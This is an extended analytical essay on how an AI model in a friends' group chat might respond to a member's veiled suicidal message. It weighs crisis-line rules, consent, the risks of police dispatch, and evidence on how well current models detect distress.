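Sam's message is easy to misread. Brien and colleagues interviewed 13 British adults who had seen someone disclose suicidal intent online, including on WhatsApp. Twelve described explicit messages. The thirteenth had a friend who said she was going away and that it would help her, and understood what the friend meant only after her death. Some of the others had doubted whether a disclosure was real, especially if the person had said similar things before. An AI can help the other members notice and interpret Sam's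 message by saying in the group that it may be about suicide, even if the AI never speaks to Sam alone.

Taking responsibility is harder. *Community and bystander interventions for the prevention of suicide* cites a study in which one of the biggest reasons for not intervening in a suicide attempt was the belief that someone closer to the person would act. Asking "whoever is closest to Sam" to call him could therefore backfire, since each friend can think of somebody closer. It is better to ask one person by name, and Jo is a good candidate because she has already asked what to do. If the AI doesn't know whom to ask, it can ask for one person to reply "I'm calling him" and another to be the backup.

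The evidence for diffusion of responsibility online is respectable but mixed. In a study by Corbitt-Hall and colleagues, also cited by Brien and colleagues, only 20–30% of people responded positively to posts in a simulated Facebook feed that suggested suicide risk. On r/sad, though, posts with more comments were more likely to get help. *Mobilizing the bystanders* reports research in which visible moderators made people more likely to flag cyberbullying, so a visible AI might encourage friends to act. Friends might equally leave the response to the AI, and none of these studies tests which is more likely.

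### Contagion, guilt and the days afterwards

An open conversation also exposes the other members to whatever Sam and his friends say. Some evidence supports the concern about contagion. *Helping or Hurting?* (2018) describes research that found signs of increased suicidal ideation in online posts after ten high-profile suicides. The findings on ordinary social media posts conflict. Brien and colleagues cite one study linking exposure to self-harm content with higher risk in viewers, and another that found no contagion from posts about suicide on X.

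What people say probably matters. In an experiment with 354 people, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) found that posts about hope and recovery, by an influencer who had survived a suicide attempt, reduced suicidal thoughts. None of this research covers a friend's veiled message in a small chat, so it gives the AI only a weak reason to discourage the friends from saying they care.

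The evidence that helping can hurt the helper is more consistent, though it comes largely from interviews and surveys. Brien and colleagues found an emotional toll among their 13 participants. Owens and colleagues found that people who had intervened in person could feel excluded and afraid because they never learned what happened next.

Blame can make this worse. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) examined a Swedish forum thread in which a man had announced his suicide. Of the 21 replies before his death, seven encouraged him and seven tried to dissuade him. Afterwards, 110 posts discussed who was responsible, and about half blamed other participants. One person wrote that they could have prevented it by calling at once. This was an extreme case on a notorious forum, and suicide rarely has a single cause, but a friend who read Sam's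 message and went back to sleep could easily think the same way.

An AI should therefore avoid telling the group that Sam's safety depends on them. It can ask Jo to make one call and explain that a crisis line can take over. The NSPA warns that if someone refuses help, other members may feel worried and responsible, and it suggests that moderators consider taking the post down and contacting the person privately. In a friends' chat, the AI could instead remind the others that they can call the crisis line about Sam or about themselves.

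For the days afterwards, the NSPA advises moderators to thank people who raised a concern and reassure them that they were right to. Moderators should also be honest about what they can't do, and encourage members to set limits on the support they offer and take breaks. The AI could do most of this in a short message to Jo. The friends will also want to know how Sam is, and that news should come from Sam, or from Jo if Sam agrees.

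The NSPA suggests posting something positive after a rough patch, such as asking people how they plan to look after themselves that evening. This would probably grate coming from an AI in a chat between friends, and one of the eight can better judge when to start joking again. The NSPA also wants people to be able to delete their own posts, because rereading them after recovering can bring the bad feelings back. If Sam deletes his message, the AI should leave it out when someone asks the following week for a summary of what they missed.

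## The case for bringing in a human, without consent if danger is imminent

An AI can write to Sam, but it can't go round to his flat, see whether he is hurt or sit with him until morning. That is why some people want it to bring in a human. They would much rather Sam agreed, but if he refuses and is about to harm himself, they think the AI should get someone to him anyway.

They reason that saving a life matters more than keeping a confidence when danger is imminent. If an ambulance comes and Sam was only talking about his exams, he may be humiliated and tell his friends less in future. Unwanted intervention can do worse harm, which is the main argument for contacting no one without consent. But the mistake can't be undone if he was serious and nobody comes. He may also change his mind about refusing help. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance (NSPA) notes that suicidal thoughts are often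 temporary and that some people who have them want their pain to stop and can't see another way out.

Sam has also told eight people, so a friend who repeats his message to a crisis line discloses less than an AI that reveals a private conversation. Still, he didn't choose to tell the police or his mother.

This argument works only if the danger really is close and the human who turns up really does help.

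### How the 988 Lifeline decides

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline (2024) has detailed rules on when its counsellors may act without consent. It last revised them in June 2024 and was due to review them again in May 2026.

The counsellor starts with the required questions about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which in a text conversation should come within the first five to seven messages. If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act and whatever is protecting them.

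The 988 Lifeline treats risk as imminent if the counsellor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. It may be enough that the person has said they want and intend to die and is capable of acting on it. The counsellor can rely on a third party's report of what the person said. An attempt in progress is a separate category, for someone who has already done something that was meant to kill them or could.

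In either case, the counsellor must first try to work with the person and use the least invasive measure that can keep them safe. That might be a friend who takes them to hospital, a visit from a mobile crisis team, or an ambulance that they agree to. Involuntary emergency intervention, which means sending police, an ambulance or another emergency service to a person who has not agreed to it, is the last resort. The counsellor can use it only if the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. The counsellor must then request help, with or without consent.

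Several people check this decision. A supervisor has to be available at all hours, and ideally approves the request before the counsellor makes it. Afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, a supervisor reviews whether something less invasive could have worked. The centre must try to confirm that the emergency services reached the person. If they didn't, staff might ring the person or a friend, or ask the police to keep checking. An AI with permission to call an ambulance could take the most drastic step of this procedure without the supervision or follow-up.

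Sam's message alone probably doesn't meet the Lifeline's definition. He hasn't stated a desire or intent to die, and nobody knows whether he is capable of acting on one. A counsellor would find out by talking to him, but an AI that can post only to the whole group can't do that safely. So the message is a good reason to get a human to talk to Sam tonight, but not yet to send the police. Sending them would be justified if he then wrote that he had already hurt himself.

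### Whether to warn the person first

The NSPA's emergency instructions are for moderators, who may have no training and no supervisor. The flow chart goes roughly as follows:

1. Are other people, or a child, at risk? If so, contact the police. Tell the person first, unless that might increase the danger to them or the child.
2. If nobody else is at risk, does the person have a clear and immediate plan, or have they already acted? If neither, go back to the ordinary advice on replying.
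3. If they have, ask them to go to hospital or call an ambulance.
4. If they won't, and the moderator feels able to help, offer to call an ambulance for them. If they accept, take their full name and address and make the call.
5. If they refuse, decide whether to contact the police without their consent. If warning them might make them more likely to take their life, contact the police without doing so. Otherwise, ask for their name and address first.

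So the NSPA prefers openness but allows secrecy when a warning could be dangerous. An AI that can post only to the group can't tell Sam's friends that help is coming without telling Sam too.

Unlike a 988 counsellor, a moderator may decide not to call. The NSPA advises moderators to talk the decision over with someone else and offers sample messages for both outcomes. In one, the moderators promise to do nothing without the person's consent. In the other, they tell the person that the police are on their way because the moderators have a responsibility to get the person help.

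That freedom is reasonable for a volunteer who runs a gardening forum, but harder to defend for a company that has an AI in millions of chats and plenty of time to decide beforehand. The NSPA wants communities to explain in advance when they would break confidentiality. Sam should be able to find out which of those two messages his group's AI would send.

### How often crisis centres send help

The best public figures come from Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988. From October 2020 to September 2021, before the line had its three-digit number, 38 crisis centres answered 336,894 calls and reported the following:

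| Category | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller at imminent risk | 10,665 | 3.2% |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 2,705 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 2,258 | 0.7% |
| Emergency services sent but couldn't find the person | 607 | 0.2% |
| No emergency response needed because the risk had fallen | 46,090 | 13.7% |

The data don't show what share of imminent-risk callers got an emergency response. The three kinds of dispatch add up to about 1.7% of calls, which is about half the share counted as imminent risk, but centres reported each category separately. They didn't say which dispatches were for callers they had counted as being at imminent risk, and one call could appear in several categories or in none. The last row is more than four times the size of the first, so most of the callers whose risk had fallen can't also be in the imminent-risk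 count.

An earlier study, which Drapeau also describes, has clearer results. In 2012, counsellors at eight centres filled in a form for each of 491 imminent-risk calls. Emergency services went out with the caller's cooperation on 19.1% of the calls and without it on 24.6%. More than half of the calls ended without an emergency response, even though the counsellor had judged the danger imminent at some point.

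Jo should expect a different pattern if she rings about Sam. In the 2020–21 data, third-party calls led to 493 dispatches without consent and 334 with it, probably because the counsellor often can't reach the person at risk to get their consent.

Crisis centres have also done too little. When researchers listened in on calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went to only six of those callers. Eight others changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did nothing to start a rescue. According to Drapeau, this is what led the Lifeline to write its guidelines on imminent risk. Those guidelines, dated December 2010, also noted how much practice differed between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. An AI could apply the same threshold every time, which would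 be an improvement only if the threshold were right. (How reliably an AI can tell danger from a false alarm is a separate question.)

None of these figures shows what happened to the people after help arrived.

### Whether crisis lines help

People who contact crisis lines generally feel better by the end. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them about phone or text services. When counsellors provided the help, distress or suicidal thoughts consistently fell during the contact. In one American study, two-thirds of suicidal users found the online chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal afterwards. Most of the studies were observational, so some people might have felt better anyway, and the long-term effects are largely unknown.

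An older review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), judged the quality of the research more harshly. It found 33 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and rated 80% at high risk of bias. The stronger trial compared counsellors who had extra training with counsellors who didn't, so it shows that training helps but not how callers would have done without a crisis line. Many studies also left out the callers at highest risk, who are the people this argument is about.

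How much a handoff to a human helps depends on the counsellor. In the calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors didn't ask half the callers about suicidal thoughts, though the 988 Lifeline now requires its counsellors to ask.

The evidence from deaths is more encouraging. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide after the launch of 988, 11% fewer than the 39,901 researchers expected from earlier trends. Deaths were 18.2% below the expected number in the states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% below it in the states with low uptake.

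Deaths also fell by 10.6% in the states where fewer people used the line, which suggests that other things were helping to bring deaths down, so the gap between the two groups of states is more informative than the headline figure. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) calls the findings strong early evidence but acknowledges that they don't show causality. Suicides at all ages then rose by nearly 250 in 2025 even as contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

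This evidence is enough to justify offering Sam a crisis line, since the offer burdens him very little. It is weaker support for forcing help on him, because most of the people in these studies had chosen to get in touch.

Some evidence also supports Jo making the call. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 131 people who were worried about a suicidal man and received advice or support from a suicide prevention centre. These relatives and friends later reported that the men had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts. But the reports didn't come from the men themselves, and four quite different programmes did about equally well.

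### Naming someone in advance

Some of the conflict over consent disappears if Sam gives it before there is a crisis. OpenAI offers a version of this to adults who use ChatGPT. It works in five steps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026):

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is inactive. Either of them can end the arrangement later.
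2. Automated systems look for signs that the user is talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no transcript or details of the chat.

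The user always gets the warning in step 3. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that without this warning there will be no human review and no alert. This is stricter than the NSPA's advice, which lets a moderator skip the warning when it might increase the danger. OpenAI's approach is probably right for an alert to a friend, because people would be less willing to sign up if the alert could go out without their knowledge. The sample alert also includes a kind reassurance that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe.

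An hour is too long to wait if Sam has already hurt himself, and OpenAI says its feature is not an emergency service. The feature suits someone who is in serious trouble but still has some time.

Few people may have switched on Trusted Contact. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated in September that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a mention of the feature. A colleague then opened a new account and wasn't told about it. When she asked, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing in distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

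A suggestion at that moment could come too late, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues had wanted something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, doubts the feature will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, partly because they tend to believe they are a burden. Sam's message sounds a little like that.

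OpenAI says the feature is for personal accounts and doesn't offer it in shared workspaces, so it wouldn't help if Sam were writing to colleagues in one. To extend it to a friends' chat, a company would have to match "Sam" to an account with a named contact. That contact might also be in the group, or even be the friend he argued with that afternoon.

### Routes out of the group

An AI in Sam's chat could make a handoff in five main ways, and each needs something that it may not have.

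| Route | What someone must know | Who must be available | Must the company be able to read the messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline details | Sam's country and language | A counsellor, once Sam gets in touch | No |
| Live transfer to a counsellor | How to reach Sam privately | A counsellor who can take over at once | No, if the chat passes directly to the service |
| Moderator | Which member wrote the message | A moderator on duty | No, if the moderator is in the chat |
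| Trusted contact | Sam's account and the contact's details | The contact and, in OpenAI's design, a reviewer | Yes, in OpenAI's design |
| Emergency services | Sam's name and location, or enough to trace him | Someone to call and answer questions | Only if the company makes the call |

Helpline details are easy to provide, but people often ignore them. Spahn and colleagues describe a Dutch trial with 772 visitors to a suicide prevention website, aimed at people who had severe suicidal thoughts but little motivation to call. Only about a third used the link to the helpline, and a message addressing their reasons for not calling didn't raise that share (33.1% with the message, 35.7% without). Members of a group chat may also live in different countries, so a number that works for one may be useless to another. Helplines can be busy too. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026)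 reports that calls, texts and chats were 15% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier.

A live transfer would spare Sam from finding a number and starting again with a stranger. It also follows the 988 Lifeline's order of steps by connecting him with a trained person while he can still choose what happens. He would have to agree, and the counsellor would need a private channel. This is probably the function most worth building, though no product for someone in Sam's position has a documented transfer of this kind.

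A moderator is most useful when they know who the members are. Someone who runs a workplace or school chat may be able to look up a member's full name, address and next of kin. In a friends' chat, the person who created the group may be asleep or may be the one in crisis.

The emergency services need to know where to go. The NSPA tells moderators to ask for an ambulance if they have the person's full name and address, and otherwise for the police, who can try to trace the person. The exact message, the time it was posted, a screenshot and an IP address (a number that can help locate an internet connection) all help, but with very little information the police may not be able to do anything. The 607 people whom emergency services couldn't find had generally been in touch with a trained counsellor, or somebody had called about them, whereas an AI may know only the writer's first name.

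Jo knows which flat Sam lives in and can answer the emergency operator's questions. In a group of friends, the AI can usually get an ambulance to Sam fastest by plainly telling one of them to call. A company that wants someone to respond on nights when nobody in the group answers would have to pay on-duty staff to read the conversation, try to reach Sam and make the call themselves.

### When the company can't read the chat

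In some products, those people would be unable to read the chats. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains the design. The user's phone encrypts each message so that only a sealed-off part of Meta's server can open it. The AI writes its reply there, the reply leaves encrypted, and the system deletes the data from memory. An outside company relays the traffic so that Meta doesn't learn who sent it.

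If this works as Meta describes, its staff can't see what Sam wrote or that he wrote it. Unless he reports the chat himself, they can't review it, alert a contact or give the police anything useful. The AI can still read every word, and Christakis and Swire point out that it can direct him to help from inside the sealed area. But it loses the context when he leaves the chat, so it would not notice if he had sounded worse each night for a week.

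This complicates the advice to move Sam into a private conversation. He may speak more freely if no company can read his messages, but then none could send someone to help him if he stopped replying.

A designer could avoid some of this by having Sam's own phone send the alert. Sam would name a contact beforehand, and the AI would trigger a short message to that person from inside the sealed area, without Meta ever seeing the conversation. But no human would check the alert before it went out, so every false alarm would reach the contact.

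Encryption does much less to stop a friend from getting help. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which will let someone in a WhatsApp conversation ask Meta AI about it privately, using the same technology. Jo could show it Sam's message and ask what to do. Meta wouldn't know that she had asked, but Jo would have the answer and could call for help to be sent to Sam's address.

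## The case for contacting no one without the person's consent

If Jo calls for help, police officers Sam never asked for may come to his door. Some hotline workers, and many people who have had such a visit, think nobody should arrange one without the person's agreement. They argue that people talk honestly about suicide only where they control what happens next, so staff at a service that may override them learn less about the people in most danger. They also argue that an unwanted visit can injure or traumatise someone who is already struggling.

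An AI that followed this view could still answer Sam, give him a crisis line number and offer to contact someone for him, but it would not tell anyone outside the chat until he agreed. This protects his privacy less than it would in a private conversation, because eight people have read his message and any of them can call someone.

### Trans Lifeline's argument

Leigh, Latty and colleagues make this case at length in *The Problem With 988* (2024). They surveyed 210 Americans who had been through a mental health crisis or serious distress, and interviewed 26 people who had used hotlines. Trans Lifeline, an American hotline for trans people, helped fund the work. It has a stake in the argument because, according to Mad in America, a site that publishes criticism of psychiatry, it doesn't send unwanted interventions.

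They complain that 988 advertises itself as confidential but requires its centres to act on imminent risk with or without consent. Callers who know this adjust what they tell the counsellor. One begins every call by denying any danger, even when actively suicidal, and then tries to sound in just the "right amount" of danger so that the counsellor doesn't hang up. Another has long-standing suicidal thoughts and calls to stop them from becoming dangerous, but finds that the word "suicide" alarms whoever answers. Of the 86 survey respondents who had spoken to a hotline, 54 said they wouldn't be comfortable revealing how suicidal they were if the hotline could track their location.

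Seventy-five of the 210 respondents said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in the future. Of these, 66 wanted to avoid emergency responders, including the police, and 60 wanted to avoid a psychiatric hospital.

In the interviews, people described officers pointing weapons at them or tackling them, and one described a sexual assault by an officer. Leigh and colleagues also cite research that found more suicide attempts after discharge among patients who had felt coerced when they were admitted to hospital. Those patients may have been more unwell to begin with, so coercion may not have caused the attempts, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that someone is safe once they reach a ward.

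The survey's figures on the visits themselves are more mixed. In Trans Lifeline's full results, 17 of the 86 hotline users had an emergency response. Eleven had agreed to it, five hadn't and one was unsure. Eleven of the 17 called the response helpful and twelve called it harmful, so at least six found it both. Five had a trauma reaction afterwards. Of all 86 users, 55 had found the hotline itself helpful.

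Seventeen people are too few to show how often visits go wrong. The researchers also recruited by word of mouth and, after a wave of fraudulent responses, only through networks they already knew. Just over half the sample was trans, and the police may treat some participants worse than they would treat Sam. The survey is better evidence that fear of a visit changes what some callers say.

An unwanted visit can also damage the person's trust in people who had nothing to do with it. Mad in America describes a survey in which some callers felt betrayed after police or crisis workers came against their explicit wishes, and became warier of friends and family too.

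### How many people fear a visit

Fear of the police is common well beyond this sample. Crime and Justice News' *Calling 988 In Mental Health Crisis Rarely Prompts 'Emergency Rescue'* cites a finding by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research and policy organisation, that around one in five adults worry about police or forced hospital treatment if they use 988. Pew's *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) gives much higher figures, with 41% concerned that law enforcement would come and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. Both findings could be correct if the higher figures covered only people who had some concern about 988 and those people made up about half of adults.

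Pew Charitable Trusts' *Topline & Methodology* (2023) reports an April 2023 survey of 5,052 adults, only 18% of whom said they knew of 988. After learning what it was for, about seven in ten respondents said they would probably use it if they or someone close to them were in a suicidal crisis. So the fear probably deters a minority, though perhaps the people with the most reason to be afraid.

Dispatches without consent are rare, at around 1% of calls or fewer, but someone deciding whether to speak can't be sure they won't face one. 988 hasn't made the risk easier to judge. In July 2022, Leigh and colleagues asked the federal agency that oversees it for figures on emergency interventions. The agency replied two years later and included none.

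### What people who confide in AI want

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About one in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to take over if hospitalized.

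The researchers asked everyone to imagine that a person tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants then ranked six replies from most to least appropriate:

- show standard crisis resources at once, before continuing
- acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources
- ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources or next steps
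- ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options
- carry on talking, and give resources only if the person asks or immediate danger becomes clear
- connect the person to a human immediately

The group ranked acknowledgement followed by resources highest overall. It was divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

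Varadarajan and colleagues then calculated a score for each participant. Three of the replies offer resources or a handoff (showing resources at once, acknowledging and then showing them, and connecting to a human), and the other three continue the conversation. The score is the average rank of the conversational replies minus the average rank of the others. Because first place counts as 1, a positive score means that the participant prefers resources or a handoff. Scores can range from −3 to +3.

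People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with any such thoughts averaged +0.54, and those with two or more signs of risk averaged +0.07. A score near zero means that people had almost no overall preference between the two kinds of reply, so it doesn't show that people at risk reject human help. The score also mixes helpline numbers with human contact, so someone who ranked the two resource replies first and second and the human last would still score +1.

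The survey didn't test why the score falls. People at higher risk may have more reason to fear the consequences of a handoff, or may have seen the standard helpline message so often that it no longer helps them much. People who have never had suicidal thoughts are also choosing for a stranger, and may care more about safety than about how it feels to lose control of the conversation.

For Sam, these preferences support the short public reply that acknowledges his message and says where to get help, and offering to connect him with a person but doing so only if he agrees. Participants whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report getting in touch with someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with such contact. This is only a correlation. The survey was also about one-to-one chats and an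 imagined disclosure, and what people prefer may not be what keeps them safe.

### Members who raise false alarms on purpose

If an AI can summon help, members of the group can use it to hurt each other. Reddit lets users report someone they think is at risk, and that person then gets a private message with crisis resources. Some users have used these reports to taunt people they disliked.

Helplines plan for similar abuse. Bristol Mind, an English mental health charity, says in *Mindline Confidentiality* that it may tell the police about callers who fake an emergency or ask staff to call the emergency services unnecessarily, and may ask its phone provider to block abusive callers. The *Helpline confidentiality policy* of CALM, a British suicide prevention charity, avoids part of the problem by refusing to summon help for third parties at all, which would stop a prankster but also turn Jo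 away.

A malicious report about Sam is unpleasant if the AI only sends him a kind message and a helpline number. But if the AI can send the police, someone could bring officers to his door by lying about him in a separate chat or typing one sentence on his unlocked phone. The AI should therefore treat a member's claim about Sam as a reason to check with him, but never as enough reason to send anyone. If Jo is sincere, she can still call the emergency services herself and answer their questions.

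### When someone may be unable to decide

Consent means less if Sam is in no state to give or refuse it. He could be drunk, exhausted or so convinced he is a burden that he turns down help he would want a week later. If the AI then respects his refusal, he might die because of a choice he wasn't really free to make.

One of Leigh and colleagues' interviewees said that "a lot of crisis comes from feeling a lack of agency", so contacting others without the person's consent could deepen the crisis by taking away the last of their control. Someone in great distress can also still understand their situation perfectly well. Leigh and colleagues want hotlines to send emergency services only on request, but a strict consent rule like this fails when someone has lost consciousness and can't request anything.

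Samaritans, which runs a listening service in the UK and the Republic of Ireland, has a more careful rule. Its volunteers listen and talk with callers about what they want to do. It keeps most of what callers say confidential, but may tell someone else if it thinks a caller can't make decisions for themselves. This covers all children, and can cover adults who don't understand the risks, can't remember the situation they are in, or lose consciousness during the call. After discussion with the caller, it may also contact other services about a child or adult at risk who is suffering abuse or harm. Its *Privacy statement* lists the police and emergency services among those it may have to inform when a child or vulnerable adult is at risk.

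The 988 Lifeline's rule for acting without a caller's consent depends mainly on how close the danger is, while Samaritans' rule depends on whether the caller is able to make their own decisions. If a lucid adult intends to die tonight and refuses all help, a 988 counsellor would have to send someone, but Samaritans would apparently keep the call confidential. Nobody has compared what happens to similar callers under the two rules, so this part of the disagreement is still mostly about values.

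Other British charities are somewhere in between. CALM breaks confidentiality without consent if someone is carrying out a suicide plan now and has already given the details the emergency services would need. Self Injury Support calls 999 if it knows who and where the person is and thinks they are at risk of significant harm or death, and it always tells the person about the call.

All three charities depend on what the caller has told them, and Samaritans doesn't require a name, so a caller can prevent unwanted intervention by staying anonymous. Sam can't stay anonymous in a group of friends. He may have posted his address in March so that people could find his birthday party, and an AI that retrieved it to send the police would be using it for something he never agreed to.

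An AI can't judge from one veiled message whether Sam is able to decide for himself. It should probably assume that he is, and contact nobody outside the chat without asking him. If he says he has already hurt himself and then stops replying or making sense, the AI should drop that assumption, tell his friends to call an ambulance, and call one itself if it can.

### Asking for consent earlier

Sam could make some of these decisions before a crisis. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already works this way in one-to-one chats, and a group assistant could privately ask each member whom it may tell, whether it may share their location, and what to do if they stop answering. Leigh and colleagues similarly recommend that hotlines let callers opt in to location tracking once they know what it could lead to.

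Sam might give permission while he is well and withdraw it in a crisis. If the AI always honors the withdrawal, the arrangement may fail in the situation he made it for, but if it never does, he has given up his right to change his mind. The AI could also ask him in advance how to handle this, since people will reasonably want different things.

Most members will never fill in a form like that, so the group also needs a rule that everyone sees on joining. For an assistant that can't contact anyone outside the chat, it might be:

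> I can read this chat. If I think someone here may be in danger, I'll say so and share a crisis line, and I may ask one of you to check on them. I can't call anyone outside the chat, so please don't rely on me in an emergency.

Accepting a group's rule is weaker than real consent, because a member who dislikes the rule may have to choose between accepting it and leaving their friends. It can justify a public reply or a request to Jo, but hardly a police visit. A company whose AI could send the police would have to say so in the rule, and some members would then write less freely, but they would at least know it could happen. Four of the 17 people in Trans Lifeline's survey who had an emergency response said the hotline never told them it was involving emergency services, and one interviewee found out when they heard the sirens.

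On the night itself, the AI can ask before it acts. The Nightline Association's *Third party disclosure policy*, for student listening services in the UK, requires volunteers to tell callers before breaking confidentiality wherever possible, and to seek their consent wherever that is possible and appropriate. If Sam has opened a private chat, the AI could write:

> Would it be all right if I asked Jo to ring you? I'd only say that you might like some company tonight. If you'd prefer someone else, or nobody, you can tell me.

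If Sam says no, the AI should ask what he is worried would happen. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest testing this approach, in which the AI finds out what makes human contact difficult, explains what it would involve, and helps the person choose a step they can manage. Sam may be refusing because he expects the police, and he might be glad to hear from Jo.

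## Whether an AI can recognise danger in a group conversation

All the advice so far assumes that the AI recognises that Sam may be in danger. It has to notice his message, work out who is at risk, judge how urgent the danger is, and decide whether to speak. Researchers have tested versions of all four tasks, mostly in one-to-one chats or on saved conversations. There seems to be no published test in which an AI answers a crisis signal in front of several people.

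### Noticing the signal

Programs have sorted posts by risk for about ten years. In 2016, research teams competed to build one for ReachOut, an Australian mental health forum for young people. Their programs graded posts as green, amber, red or crisis, so that moderators could read the most urgent ones first. Moderators still wrote the replies, whereas a language model can now both grade a post and reply to it.

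Current models usually notice when someone tells them about a crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and finalised a checklist for each reply, and three AI models marked the replies. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, and the best met 93.3%. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. It was probably describing the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

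Models do worse when someone only hints at a problem. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a script of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of which amounts to a crisis on its own. One version puts all five signs in the last message, and the other spreads them through the conversation. Two mental health support workers decided how strong the AI's reply to each should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

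| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The middle column makes the models look worse than they are. GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of the spread-out conversations, but it suggested some kind of support in 71%. The researchers scored only the reply to the last message, so a model that had recommended a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit for it. They also tested the models without the instructions, memory and safety filters that a finished product might add. Even so, most of the models responded much more weakly to the same five facts when the user mentioned them one at a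 time.

In a group, the hints would be further apart. Sam might mention on Monday that he isn't sleeping and on Thursday that he has given up football, with two hundred messages from other people in between.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to make ChatGPT better at recognising danger in one-to-one chats. In May, the company reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the warning signs came in separate conversations. It didn't publish the rates themselves, so the 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

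The closest test in a real group setting is a Chinese study, *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 13,312 stretches of conversation from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide. A typical stretch had about 19 messages from four or five people. More than 40 models sorted one member's risk into six categories, ranging from no risk to an attempt, with a separate category for encouraging suicide or abusing others. Without extra training, the best model scored about 77 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Given only the member's suspicious message, it scored about 71.

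The surrounding conversation helps, though less than one might expect. Looking for alarming words isn't enough either, since 37.6% of the high-risk stretches contained only indirect expressions such as slang and metaphor. The results may also be too optimistic. For part of the data, 17 models voted on the labels, and the researchers left out the 36.1% of conversations on which the models couldn't agree. A message like Sam's might well have been left out. But Sam's friends probably don't use the coded language that people in a group about suicide use, which could make their chat easier to read.

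### Working out who is at risk

One member of those Telegram groups, whom Wang and colleagues call Alice, wrote explicitly about dying and suicide. A friend's reply made clear that she had just lost a game, and psychologists judged her to be at low risk. An AI that answered Alice within a second would not have seen that reply. Unless a message suggests imminent risk, an AI in a group may do better to wait a minute and see what the friends say.

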